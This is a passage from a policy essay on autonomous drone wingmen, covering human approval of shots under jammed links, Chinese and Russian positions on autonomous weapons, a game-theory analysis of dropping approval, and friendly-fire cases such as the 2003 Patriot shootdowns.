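The drone could hold fire and circle where it is. If it survives until the link returns, the pilot can decide then, with the aircraft 26 km away. Enemy fighters with missiles that reach 60 km could fire after 67 seconds. If the drone failed to dodge, a missile would hit it a minute later, shortly before the pilot regained contact.

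The drone could fire only in self-defence. It would shoot at an incoming missile, and perhaps also at the aircraft that launched it. With the numbers used so far, if the drone returned fire within about 14 seconds, its missile would hit first, because the enemy fighter is flying towards it. But the drone would often fail to detect a launch 60 km away. If the two aircraft are airliners, they launch nothing, so the drone leaves them alone.

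Or it could attack under prior authorization. Once the two aircraft came within 60 km, the drone would fire if they matched a listed model and met all the other conditions. If it recognised only one of them, it would fire at that one.

| Response | What a person judged beforehand | What the software worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | Giving up the position is better than risking a wrong shot or losing the drone | The link had failed |
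| Hold fire | Losing the drone is better than risking a wrong shot | The link had failed and the aircraft were approaching |
| Fire in self-defence | Which actions count as an attack on the drone | The aircraft had launched a missile |
| Attack under prior authorization | Any aircraft that meets the conditions is an enemy worth a missile | These two aircraft met the conditions |

Losing the link does not remove human judgment entirely, because a person made a judgment in every row of the table. But no one judged these two particular aircraft in any row, and prior authorization does not replace that judgment, which per-shot approval provides.

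If the link is lost for three minutes, having the drone return home does little harm unless it is protecting something that can't move away, such as a base or a slow tanker aircraft. The case for prior authorization gets stronger as the gaps get longer, but the commander's information also gets older. A commander could combine the responses, for example by letting the drone defend itself for a few minutes before it returns home.

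### New facts and old orders

An order can't reflect facts that arise after it is given, but the drone's sensors can detect some of them. If an airliner makes an emergency diversion into the box, software that reliably distinguishes airliners from fighters can identify it.

A drone's sensors can't detect a ceasefire, because an enemy fighter looks the same a minute before it and a minute after. But if the drone's permission to attack expires after 20 minutes, it can break a ceasefire for at most 20 minutes. When commanders know about a ceasefire in advance, they can set permissions to expire before it begins. The Korean armistice of 1953, for instance, took effect twelve hours after the signing. Sudden ceasefires are still a danger, as are permissions that last all day.

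Surrender is a smaller problem at long range, because a person 60 km away couldn't see a pilot rock the wings or lower the landing gear to signal it. The pilot could also surrender by radio, and somebody on the ground might hear, but they couldn't tell the drone without the link.

The mission can also change after the link fails. If headquarters wants to send a rescue helicopter through the box ten minutes later, it can't tell the drone, but it can tell the helicopter crew to stay out until the drone's permission expires. This works only if everyone knows where the box is and when the permission expires, so clear limits help the rest of the force as well as the drone.

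A target selected before the link fails may move before the drone reaches it. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If the drones break the law while doing so, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Aircraft scatter faster, and if the drone loses track of a selected fighter for three minutes, the fighter could be anywhere within 54 km of its last position, an area of about 9,000 square kilometres. A sensible rule would cancel the selection when the drone loses track, even though the pilot's choice was good when she made it.

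Engineers must also decide what the drone should do when it receives no message from the pilot. They could make the permission lapse unless she renews it every 30 seconds. She could then always stop the drone by doing nothing, but an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link, which is the weakness that prior authorization was supposed to remove. If the permission instead lasts until a set time, jamming doesn't disarm the drone and may hurt the enemy by blocking an order to stop. An enemy who knows this has less reason to jam. A cancellation is as short as an approval, so it would get through unless the jamming were nearly complete.

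### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes a more careful way to give orders in advance, borrowed from medicine. Patients use advance care directives to set out which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would similarly use an "advance control directive" to set out what an autonomous weapon may do when people can't follow events. Devitt accepts that training can speed up snap decisions but argues that nobody can speed up careful reasoning, so people should do it beforehand.

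The preparation is the useful part, because commanders would work with the weapon during development and in exercises, and watch it act in simulations slowed enough for people to follow. A commander could watch a few hundred simulated link failures, with airliners in some and friendly jets in others, and mark each shot he would have refused. If he refused many of them, the conditions would need tightening. If he refused almost none, he would have good reason to sign them. Afterwards, investigators could compare what the drone did with the conditions he had signed.

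However, the medical comparison fails when new facts arise. A doctor following a patient's directive can see that the situation isn't the one the patient imagined, but a drone that has lost its link has no person to notice this. The patient is also deciding about their own care, while the commander is deciding what will happen to other people, who haven't agreed to it.

Devitt acknowledges that the proposal describes a method and leaves out legal requirements, operational limits and risk assessment. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough. This affects who is to blame because, on the account of moral responsibility Devitt uses, people aren't responsible for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen. A commander who signed a good directive might therefore not be morally responsible if an airliner later strayed into the box and was destroyed, and it isn't clear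 that anyone else would be.

### What "meaningful human control" would require

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would be legal only under meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch reports that more than 70 countries think a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions is necessary.

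The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters in practice when a drone has no link. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that stops a weapon from doing harm. A commander who gives prior authorization has exercised judgment but can't perform the act. The 2023 directive dropped several references to "control", and a Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch is right to object that the Pentagon still hasn't said how much judgment is "appropriate".

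Horowitz replies that meaningful human control implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to supervise weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Nobody can deactivate an AIM-120 in the last seconds of its flight. Supporters of the standard could reasonably accept the missile, since a pilot chose its target less than a minute earlier, but then they are allowing some time without control. They have to say how much, because the word "meaningful" doesn't specify an amount. A limit in minutes, based on how far an airliner could fly in that time, would be easier to debate and easier for a commander to obey.

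### Approval in name only

Human judgment can also disappear while the link still works, if the pilot sees only a label and has about five seconds for each request. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote American diplomats who made this point during United Nations talks. The diplomats said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little if any judgment, even with control over every part of the weapon.

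The United States had an interest in making this argument, because it opposes a treaty that would require human control, but the argument is still good. A person's approval counts as judgment only if she would have refused had the facts been different, and a pilot who sees only the label can't tell whether they are. The commander may have thought more in an hour with the map than such a pilot does in five seconds. The pilot's one advantage is that she may know about something that happened a minute ago.

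If a pilot's approval is a weak check, the pilot may need better information or fewer requests, but that weakness isn't by itself a reason to drop approval. The commander's limits can also apply while the link works, with the pilot as a further check. Firlej and Taeihagh find both kinds of control in the 2012 directive, which relies mainly on good design and falls back on the operator when a weapon can't carry out the operator's intentions.

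The Air Force could also use the simulator test with planted friendly aircraft to measure how much the pilot's check helps, by running the same patrols again under a commander's prior authorization. If the pilots approved nearly everything the software labelled hostile, including the friendly jets, their approval would add little besides delay.

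## Will adversaries remove humans, and would that force others to follow?

An air force sets limits like these for itself, and Kendall doubts it can keep them once the enemy has dropped its own. China matters most here, because the US Air Force is buying its drone wingmen mainly with China in mind. Russia has far more recent experience of drone warfare, though hardly any of it comes from fights between jets.

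### Chinese writing on AI and command

Chinese military writers expect future warfare to be "intelligentized". *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines the term broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general who used to work for the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, called intelligentized warfare a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

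Some of this writing resembles Kendall's argument. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, which includes China's air force and navy), Chinese authors expect AI to speed up every step from collecting intelligence to making a decision, and some conclude that this will increase the advantage of moving first. Some also think that cheap robots will make war more likely, because fewer people will die and fighting will cost less.

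But militaries can decide faster without leaving the decision to machines. Iida, a Japanese defence researcher, found in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) that Chinese writers assume "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become normal, with AI and officers each supplying what the other lacks. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes a continuing debate inside the PLA, in which Wang Ronghui, a well-known scholar, accepts that working with machines makes an army more efficient but argues that winning takes initiative and creativity, which people have far more of than machines.

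An article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, went further on 31 December 2024. It favoured an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Commanders would keep the final decisions, partly because nobody can see how an AI reached its answer and an AI can't take responsibility for being wrong. PLA Daily writes mainly for Chinese soldiers, so this is somewhat better evidence than a speech to foreign diplomats, although its editors know that foreigners read it.

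The slogan doesn't settle whether a human will approve each shot by a drone wingman, because an order to shoot down any enemy fighter in a certain area before 14:30 also counts as a human planning and an AI executing. The article is mostly about strategy and tactics, so it isn't a promise that a Chinese pilot will approve each missile.

### What China has told other governments

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and China says it would accept a ban on some of them. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) distinguishes "unacceptable" weapons, which a treaty should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which each country should regulate in its own way. It lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind. The table applies them to a drone wingman that hunts enemy fighters for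 an hour under prior authorization, with no link to its pilot.

| Characteristic | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Carries a lethal weapon | Yes |
| No human involvement during the whole task | Arguably, once the link is down |
| No way to stop it once started | Yes, until the link returns or the permission expires |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it attacks only listed types in a set area |
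| Learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No |

The drone has at most three of the five, so China's proposal wouldn't ban it. Almost no weapon that an air force would want has all five, since few commanders want a machine that attacks everything and changes itself unpredictably. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, makes a similar criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He thinks China, by requiring all five at once, has left itself room for weapons that a person supervises without approving each attack.

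The drone doesn't fit China's category of acceptable weapons either. Those must be weapons that "can be suspended by human beings at any time", and nobody can suspend a drone that isn't receiving messages. Read strictly, that clause is tougher than Directive 3000.09, which lets a commander authorize attacks in advance. But China hasn't proposed any way to verify compliance, and it leaves each country to choose its own safeguards.

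In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that it would support negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", after governments agree on what the treaty should cover. A few weeks later 156 countries backed a UN resolution urging faster work on one. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Lieber Institute.

The most recent promise came from Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This is an American account of the meeting, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep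 humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported a week later that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding probably doesn't cover drone wingmen, because a drone shooting down one fighter in the middle of a war is hard to describe as a major military action.

### What China has built

China displayed many uncrewed aircraft in 2025 and 2026. The best known is the GJ-11, a stealthy jet weighing over 10 tonnes. Satam describes it in *Our Best Look Yet at China’s GJ-11 UCAV* (2026) as fairly high-end, unlike the cheaper American drone wingmen, though people often compare their roles. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released film of it flying in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D jamming jet.

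State media give the most detail. Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026) quotes a commentator who says the GJ-11 hit its target with its first shot in training, and that this showed it was ready for combat. The newspaper's earlier report, *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), credits two human operators with the hit. So people were operating the drone in the only Chinese shot with any public detail. The GJ-11 is built to attack targets on the ground or at sea, so the shot is only indirect evidence about air combat.

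| Chinese aircraft | What has happened by early December 2026 | What is public about who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | Several built; formation flights with fighters; at least one live strike in training | Two operators made the first live strike |
| GJ-21, the naval version | Took off from and landed on an amphibious assault ship in October 2026 | Nothing |
| GJ-3A, a larger propeller drone | First shown in August 2026; a magazine editor says it can fight other aircraft | Nothing |
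| Wingman and "air superiority" drones | Paraded in Beijing in September 2025 | State media mention "autonomous collaboration" |
| An unnamed stealth drone | On display for the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026 | Nothing, and its role is uncertain |

The GJ-11 is probably in service or close to it, and the naval version is in testing. Several of the others are known mainly from parades and film. Liang writes in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (2026) that the unnamed drone looks a bit like a wingman but doesn't seem to have an internal weapons bay. An expert on Chinese television suggested that it could be a practice target for other aircraft.

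In November, Song Zhongping, a military commentator whom Chinese state media often quote, distinguished two ways for drones and crewed jets to work together. In one, a crewed aircraft controls drones that attack, scout and guide missiles for it. In the other, drones with very advanced AI fight alongside crewed jets as true wingmen. He told Global Times that these wingmen were "still under development and not yet a reality". Chinese state media have no obvious reason to understate China's drones, so this is fairly good evidence that China had not yet fielded a machine that could do what Kendall fears, but much weaker evidence about what it will have by 2030.

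None of this footage can show how the software handles the decision to fire, and outsiders have little else to go on. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that it isn't possible to measure accurately how far China has integrated AI into its forces. China must review new weapons for their legality, but it reveals very little about those reviews. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA analyst, said in 2024 that "we don't really know how good the Chinese are" at military AI, according to The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication.

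### Russia

Russia has been much blunter than China at the UN. At the Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026, a clear majority of governments initially backed negotiating a binding treaty by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russian diplomats rejected the word "negotiate", and that the final text promised only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, which gives any one country a veto. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) similarly describes the outcome and activists' complaint against Russia and the United States.

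A government's refusal to sign a treaty is poor evidence that it will let machines fire without a human decision. The United States resisted the same treaty language, yet the US Air Force promises that a person will decide when its drone wingmen shoot.

Russia's weapons in Ukraine provide a little more evidence. Its Shahed attack drones guide themselves through Ukrainian jamming, but mostly towards places that someone chose before launch, and with the poor accuracy described earlier. Its Lancet is a small drone that flies around until it finds a target to dive into. Zak Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Cipher Brief in 2024 that some Lancets carried Nvidia AI chips, and that there was "some evidence the autonomy is generally not great". His assessment is old for a fast-moving field, but it is consistent with what activists told the Associated Press in November 2026, that drones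 able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts but had not been widely rolled out.

Russia's closest equivalent to a drone wingman is the S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy jet. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. Evidently its software couldn't fly it home, or the Russians didn't trust it to.

Russia therefore seems willing to release machines it cannot recall, as long as missing the target does it little harm. No public evidence shows that it has a machine that can pick out enemy fighters in the air, or that it would trust one near its own pilots.

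### Would an authoritarian military delegate more or less?

There are good reasons to expect authoritarian governments to hand over firing decisions to machines more readily than democracies, as people often assume, but also good reasons to expect the opposite.

Such governments may delegate less mainly because they like to keep control of force. In the PLA, political officers share command with military ones, and Xi has purged several of his most senior generals since 2023. A leader who doesn't trust his generals may not trust a machine their engineers programmed. He also has little to gain from a drone that starts a crisis Beijing didn't order. The PLA Daily article complains that nobody can see inside AI or hold it responsible, as one would expect from officers who may have to explain its mistakes to the Party.

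However, distrust of subordinates can also favour machines, because software doesn't defect or refuse orders. A central staff could set the conditions for firing and load the same ones onto every drone, which would give it tighter control than it has over several hundred pilots. The more Chinese leaders doubt their pilots, who haven't fought a serious air battle in decades, the more attractive that control becomes.

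China might also delegate more decisions to machines because it expects jamming. It told the UN that the main purpose of autonomy is to "reduce the dependence on human and external resources" and to help a weapon survive on the battlefield. American forces would certainly try to jam Chinese links. But geography would help China near its own coast, because ground stations on the mainland could reach a high-flying drone over the Taiwan Strait directly, and relay aircraft would have a short trip from base. American forces would be operating far from home, so if jamming leads any country to remove humans, the United States might well do so first.

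Less public scrutiny also makes delegation easier. If a Chinese drone shot down a Chinese fighter, the public might never hear of it, whereas a similar American accident would probably lead to hearings in Congress. The retired American general Philip Breedlove told The Cipher Brief that opponents would be "eminently less concerned with collateral damage". He may be right about civilians, but the claim is less convincing for friendly fire, because the air force loses a fighter even if the public never finds out.

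These reasons aren't enough for a forecast, but a reasonable guess is that China would tightly control when and where its drones fight and be fairly willing to let them choose targets within those limits. American commanders could do roughly the same with prior authorization.

### Does one side's autonomy force the other's?

If China drops human approval, whether the United States should follow depends on how many aircraft it would gain and lose by doing so. Invented numbers make this easier to see.

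Suppose two air forces each shoot down 20 of the other's aircraft. A side that stops requiring human approval to fire shoots down 10 more because its drones fire sooner, but they also shoot down some of its own aircraft by mistake. Each side's score is the number of enemy aircraft it shoots down minus the number of aircraft it loses, including those shot down by its own drones.

If the machines are reliable and make only 4 such mistakes, the scores are:

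| | China keeps approval | China drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps approval** | US 0, China 0 | US −10, China +6 |
| **US drops approval** | US +6, China −10 | US −4, China −4 |

The United States does better by dropping approval whether China keeps it (+6 against 0) or drops it (−4 against −10). The same is true for China, so both drop it and end up at −4, although both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the kind of race people usually have in mind when they say that restraint is too dangerous.

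Now suppose the machines are unreliable and make 14 mistakes.

| | China keeps approval | China drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps approval** | US 0, China 0 | US −10, China −4 |
| **US drops approval** | US −4, China −10 | US −14, China −14 |

Here each side does better by keeping approval, whatever the other does, so restraint is stable without a treaty or trust. The top right cell shows that an enemy's new weapon can do harm without being worth copying. If China drops approval and the United States keeps it, the United States scores −10, but copying China would lower its score to −14.

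China's decision doesn't affect America's best choice in either table. That choice depends only on whether the extra aircraft shot down (10) outnumber the mistakes (4 or 14). If they do, the Air Force should drop human approval even against an enemy that keeps it, and the case for doing so doesn't require Kendall's premise about adversaries.

The premise that adversaries will remove humans matters if speed helps more against a fast enemy than against a slow one. It plausibly does, because a drone that waits for approval while facing an enemy that doesn't may be shot down before the answer comes. Suppose dropping approval is worth 5 aircraft against an enemy that still waits and 15 against one that doesn't, but loses 10 through mistakes. Then dropping approval first loses a net 5 aircraft, while dropping it after the enemy has done so gains a net 5. Both sides can keep approval as long as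 each believes the other is keeping it. With these numbers, the United States should switch once it thinks there is a better than even chance that China has. An agreement would help most in this case, but Kendall's point about verification is also most damaging here, because inspectors can't see whether an aircraft is set to wait for approval.

Which situation an air force is in depends on two quantities. One is how much of a disadvantage waiting for a human creates, which seems to be small when one pilot is judging one contact at long range and large when one pilot has eight drones. The other is how often the drones shoot the wrong aircraft, which depends on the software and on who else is flying nearby. The first table may apply over empty ocean with only enemy fighters about, and the second in a sky full of friendly jets, so the same two air forces could move from one to the other within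 a day.

The two sides may also count mistakes differently. Any air force that destroys its own fighter by mistake loses an aircraft, but destroying an airliner by mistake lowers the score only of a government that cares about the mistake. The first table could then apply to China and the second to the United States, giving China +6 and the United States −10. Kendall's worry is most serious in this case. Yet the United States would still do worse by copying China, so it would need some other answer.

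### Other answers to a faster enemy

One answer is to buy more aircraft. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War how numbers trade against quality when every aircraft can fire at every other. A larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes across more aircraft, so its strength grows with the *square* of its numbers:

strength = effectiveness of each aircraft × (number of aircraft)²

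If waiting for approval made each American drone only half as effective as a Chinese one, the Air Force would need about 141 drones to match 100 Chinese ones, since 0.5 × 141² is roughly 100². At a third of a crewed fighter's price, the extra 41 would cost about as much as 14 fighters. If waiting reduced each drone's effectiveness by only a tenth, five extra drones would be enough. The formula is optimistic, because in a real battle not every drone can fire at every enemy drone, and China can build more aircraft too. Extra drones would also need extra pilots or controllers, or the queue of approval requests would grow and make the wait longer.

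Longer-range missiles give the pilot more time to decide. In the long-range example, the enemy fired at 60 km while the American pilot was still thinking. If her drone's missile could reach 78 km, she could take 30 seconds to decide and the drone would still fire at the same moment as the enemy. Better sensors also help. The two aircraft close 6 km every 10 seconds, so each extra 6 km of detection range gives her 10 more seconds. Stealth reduces both advantages, because a J-20 or a GJ-11 is hard to detect at 78 km and a long-range missile is no use against an aircraft the drone hasn't found.

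Better links would help as well, and the cheapest improvement may be for the pilot to fly closer to her drones.

The Air Force could also fool the enemy's machines with jamming and decoys. Suppose that 20 enemy drones carry four missiles each, and that every American aircraft flies with two decoys that the enemy's software can't tell from the real thing. About 53 of the 80 missiles would then go to decoys. More cautious software would waste fewer missiles, but it would also give back some of the speed that the enemy dropped approval to get. (A Chinese pilot looking at a symbol on a screen might be fooled just as easily, so decoys are a good answer to Chinese drones in general and only partly an answer to autonomy.)

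All of these measures cost money and take years, whereas dropping human approval mostly requires changing software and orders. That is the best argument for matching the enemy, and it is strong if the software already works.

### A race, or a choice?

Kendall's subtitle, "Whether We Like It Or Not", puts him among those who think the change is coming regardless. CSIS's *Are Soldiers Obsolete?*, an interview with him about the book, adds a more hopeful reason to take part in the race, that better weapons could deter China and so help prevent a war. The worry is older than the drone wingman programme. In 2017 and 2018, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues asked whether American self-restraint would be a disadvantage if opponents didn't share it, in a study that the Air Force commissioned from the research organisation RAND, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

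Hill and Gerras take the same view, and so, in a way, does Mako. Mako is not enthusiastic about autonomous weapons but sees no realistic prospect of enough outside pressure to move China towards stricter rules.

Campaigners for a treaty reply that governments are choosing this outcome. Most countries at Geneva wanted negotiations, but a few powerful ones blocked them. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained to the Associated Press that governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Løvold concludes that countries serious about rules will have to write them in a forum where no single state has a veto. Such a treaty could contain strong rules and still leave out China, Russia and the United States, the countries whose drones might fight each other.

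Governments have set at least one precedent for restraint, which China suggests following. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had made much use of them. But cheating would be harder to detect in air combat, because a fighter shot down by a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved the shot, while soldiers blinded by lasers would be evidence of a violation.

The two camps are partly arguing about different decisions, because an air force can build and test software that fires without human approval and still leave it switched off. If turning it on safely would take a week, the United States could wait to see what China does before deciding, but if it would take three years of testing and a senior review, planners would have to start long before they knew. Neither country can see whether the other's software is switched on, so if the United States has its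 software ready, Chinese planners may assume it is on.

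## Would machines that fire on their own shoot the wrong aircraft?

Whether an air force gains by switching on such software depends largely on how often its drones would shoot down friendly aircraft, a mistake called fratricide or friendly fire. Nobody has published an error rate for drone wingmen. But the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems have had automatic modes since the 1980s, and investigators have studied the worst mistakes their crews made with them.

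### Telling a friend from an enemy

Friendly aircraft send coded radio replies as part of a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes two versions in use over Iraq in 2003, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply because of a fault, and that enemy aircraft never reply. If 100 friendly aircraft are flying for every enemy, a silent aircraft is as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

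The radar echo helps a little, because a jet engine's spinning fan blades add a flicker that differs between engine types. But neither the flicker nor the signals from the contact's own radar do much to distinguish friend from foe when both sides fly the same aircraft, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Su-27. Height, speed and direction help too, but friendly jets sometimes fly like threats. A fighter descending to land, for example, can look like an incoming missile to a radar near the airbase.

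Often the best clue to an aircraft's identity comes from outside the drone. If a radar plane watched the contact take off from a friendly airfield and followed it from there, the drone needs only that fact to identify it as friendly. Air forces call this a shared track, and the drone receives it over a data link.

Jamming damages most of these clues. Shared tracks stop arriving when the link fails, and the coded reply may fail even before the pilot's approval does. In the earlier example, the pilot was 20 km behind her drone and the jammer was 80 km in front of it, which made the jamming at the drone about 6 times as strong as her signal. Suppose a friendly F-16 is also 80 km in front, with a transponder as powerful as her radio. Its reply travels four times as far as her approval, so the jamming is about 100 times as strong as the reply. Pointing the drone's antenna back at the pilot protects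 her signal but not the reply, because the F-16 and the jammer lie in the same direction. IFF also uses two fixed frequencies, so it can't hop away from the jamming as a radio can.

The jamming that is supposed to make autonomy necessary also makes the drone worse at telling friends from enemies. If the jamming is brief, the harm is limited because the drone's own radar can keep tracking the contacts it had already identified. After ten minutes, many of the aircraft around it may be new.

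### The Patriot cases of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a US Army Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

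The British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also too broad, because it covered models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reports that these operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

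One of the board's findings bears on Kendall's argument about speed. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them. A drone has nobody aboard, so in such a case a commander can order it to wait and accept the risk of losing it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence summary lists this isolation among the causes. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly despite its silence. The board suspected that the isolation was also part of the reason the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes, which would have given it a second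 way to check. Although nobody was jamming the battery, its crew were in much the same position as a drone with a jammed link.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

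On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot. By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But in automatic mode, the computer fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the predicted position, where there was no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

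In CENTCOM's simpler account, given in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the battery and its headquarters both mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's account, a human was formally in the loop, since nothing would have launched without the officer's order, but the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that crews operated Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. Automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged 9 ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The panel also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because American systems shared tracks badly. It still judged Patriot's missile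 defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles did damage.

Hawley traces the trouble to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's engineers adapted their automatic mode from it, although Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He thinks people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one.

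After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added checks on the decision to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it didn't lengthen their training much. Mistakes like those of 2003 kept happening in later tests, especially when events departed from the test script. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit display a warning for every kind of IFF failure.

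### People shoot the wrong aircraft too

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They had about four minutes between the aircraft appearing on radar and the decision to fire, far longer than a pilot with a queue of requests would get. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, notes that the ship's Aegis system had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

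Ding blames the design of the system more than the crew. The display didn't indicate whether a contact was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out themselves during the fight by comparing altitudes from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s and been overruled. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone. If so, when the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier.

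This is probably the best historical case for letting software decide, because software wouldn't have misread its own altitude data. But software might still have fired. Fighters climb too, so the altitude alone couldn't identify the contact as an airliner.

In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawks over Iraq, killing 26 people. The F-15 pilots had flown past for a closer look and still mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. GAO (1997), the audit office of Congress, later reviewed the case.

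The United States has also lost at least four fighters to friendly fire in the war with Iran that began in early 2026. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on 2 March, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the F-15Es soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Janes, a defence publisher, describes that claim as uncorroborated. Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* reports that Kuwait's F/A-18s carry equipment that can send IFF queries. If both reports are right, a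 human pilot made the mistake in a jet that had this equipment.

The fourth was an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Its pilot ejected and survived. CENTCOM's preliminary finding is that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft caused the crash, following several Iranian drone and missile launches (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The investigation is still open. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Slayton also reports that in December 2024 the Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea while trying to intercept Houthi missiles.

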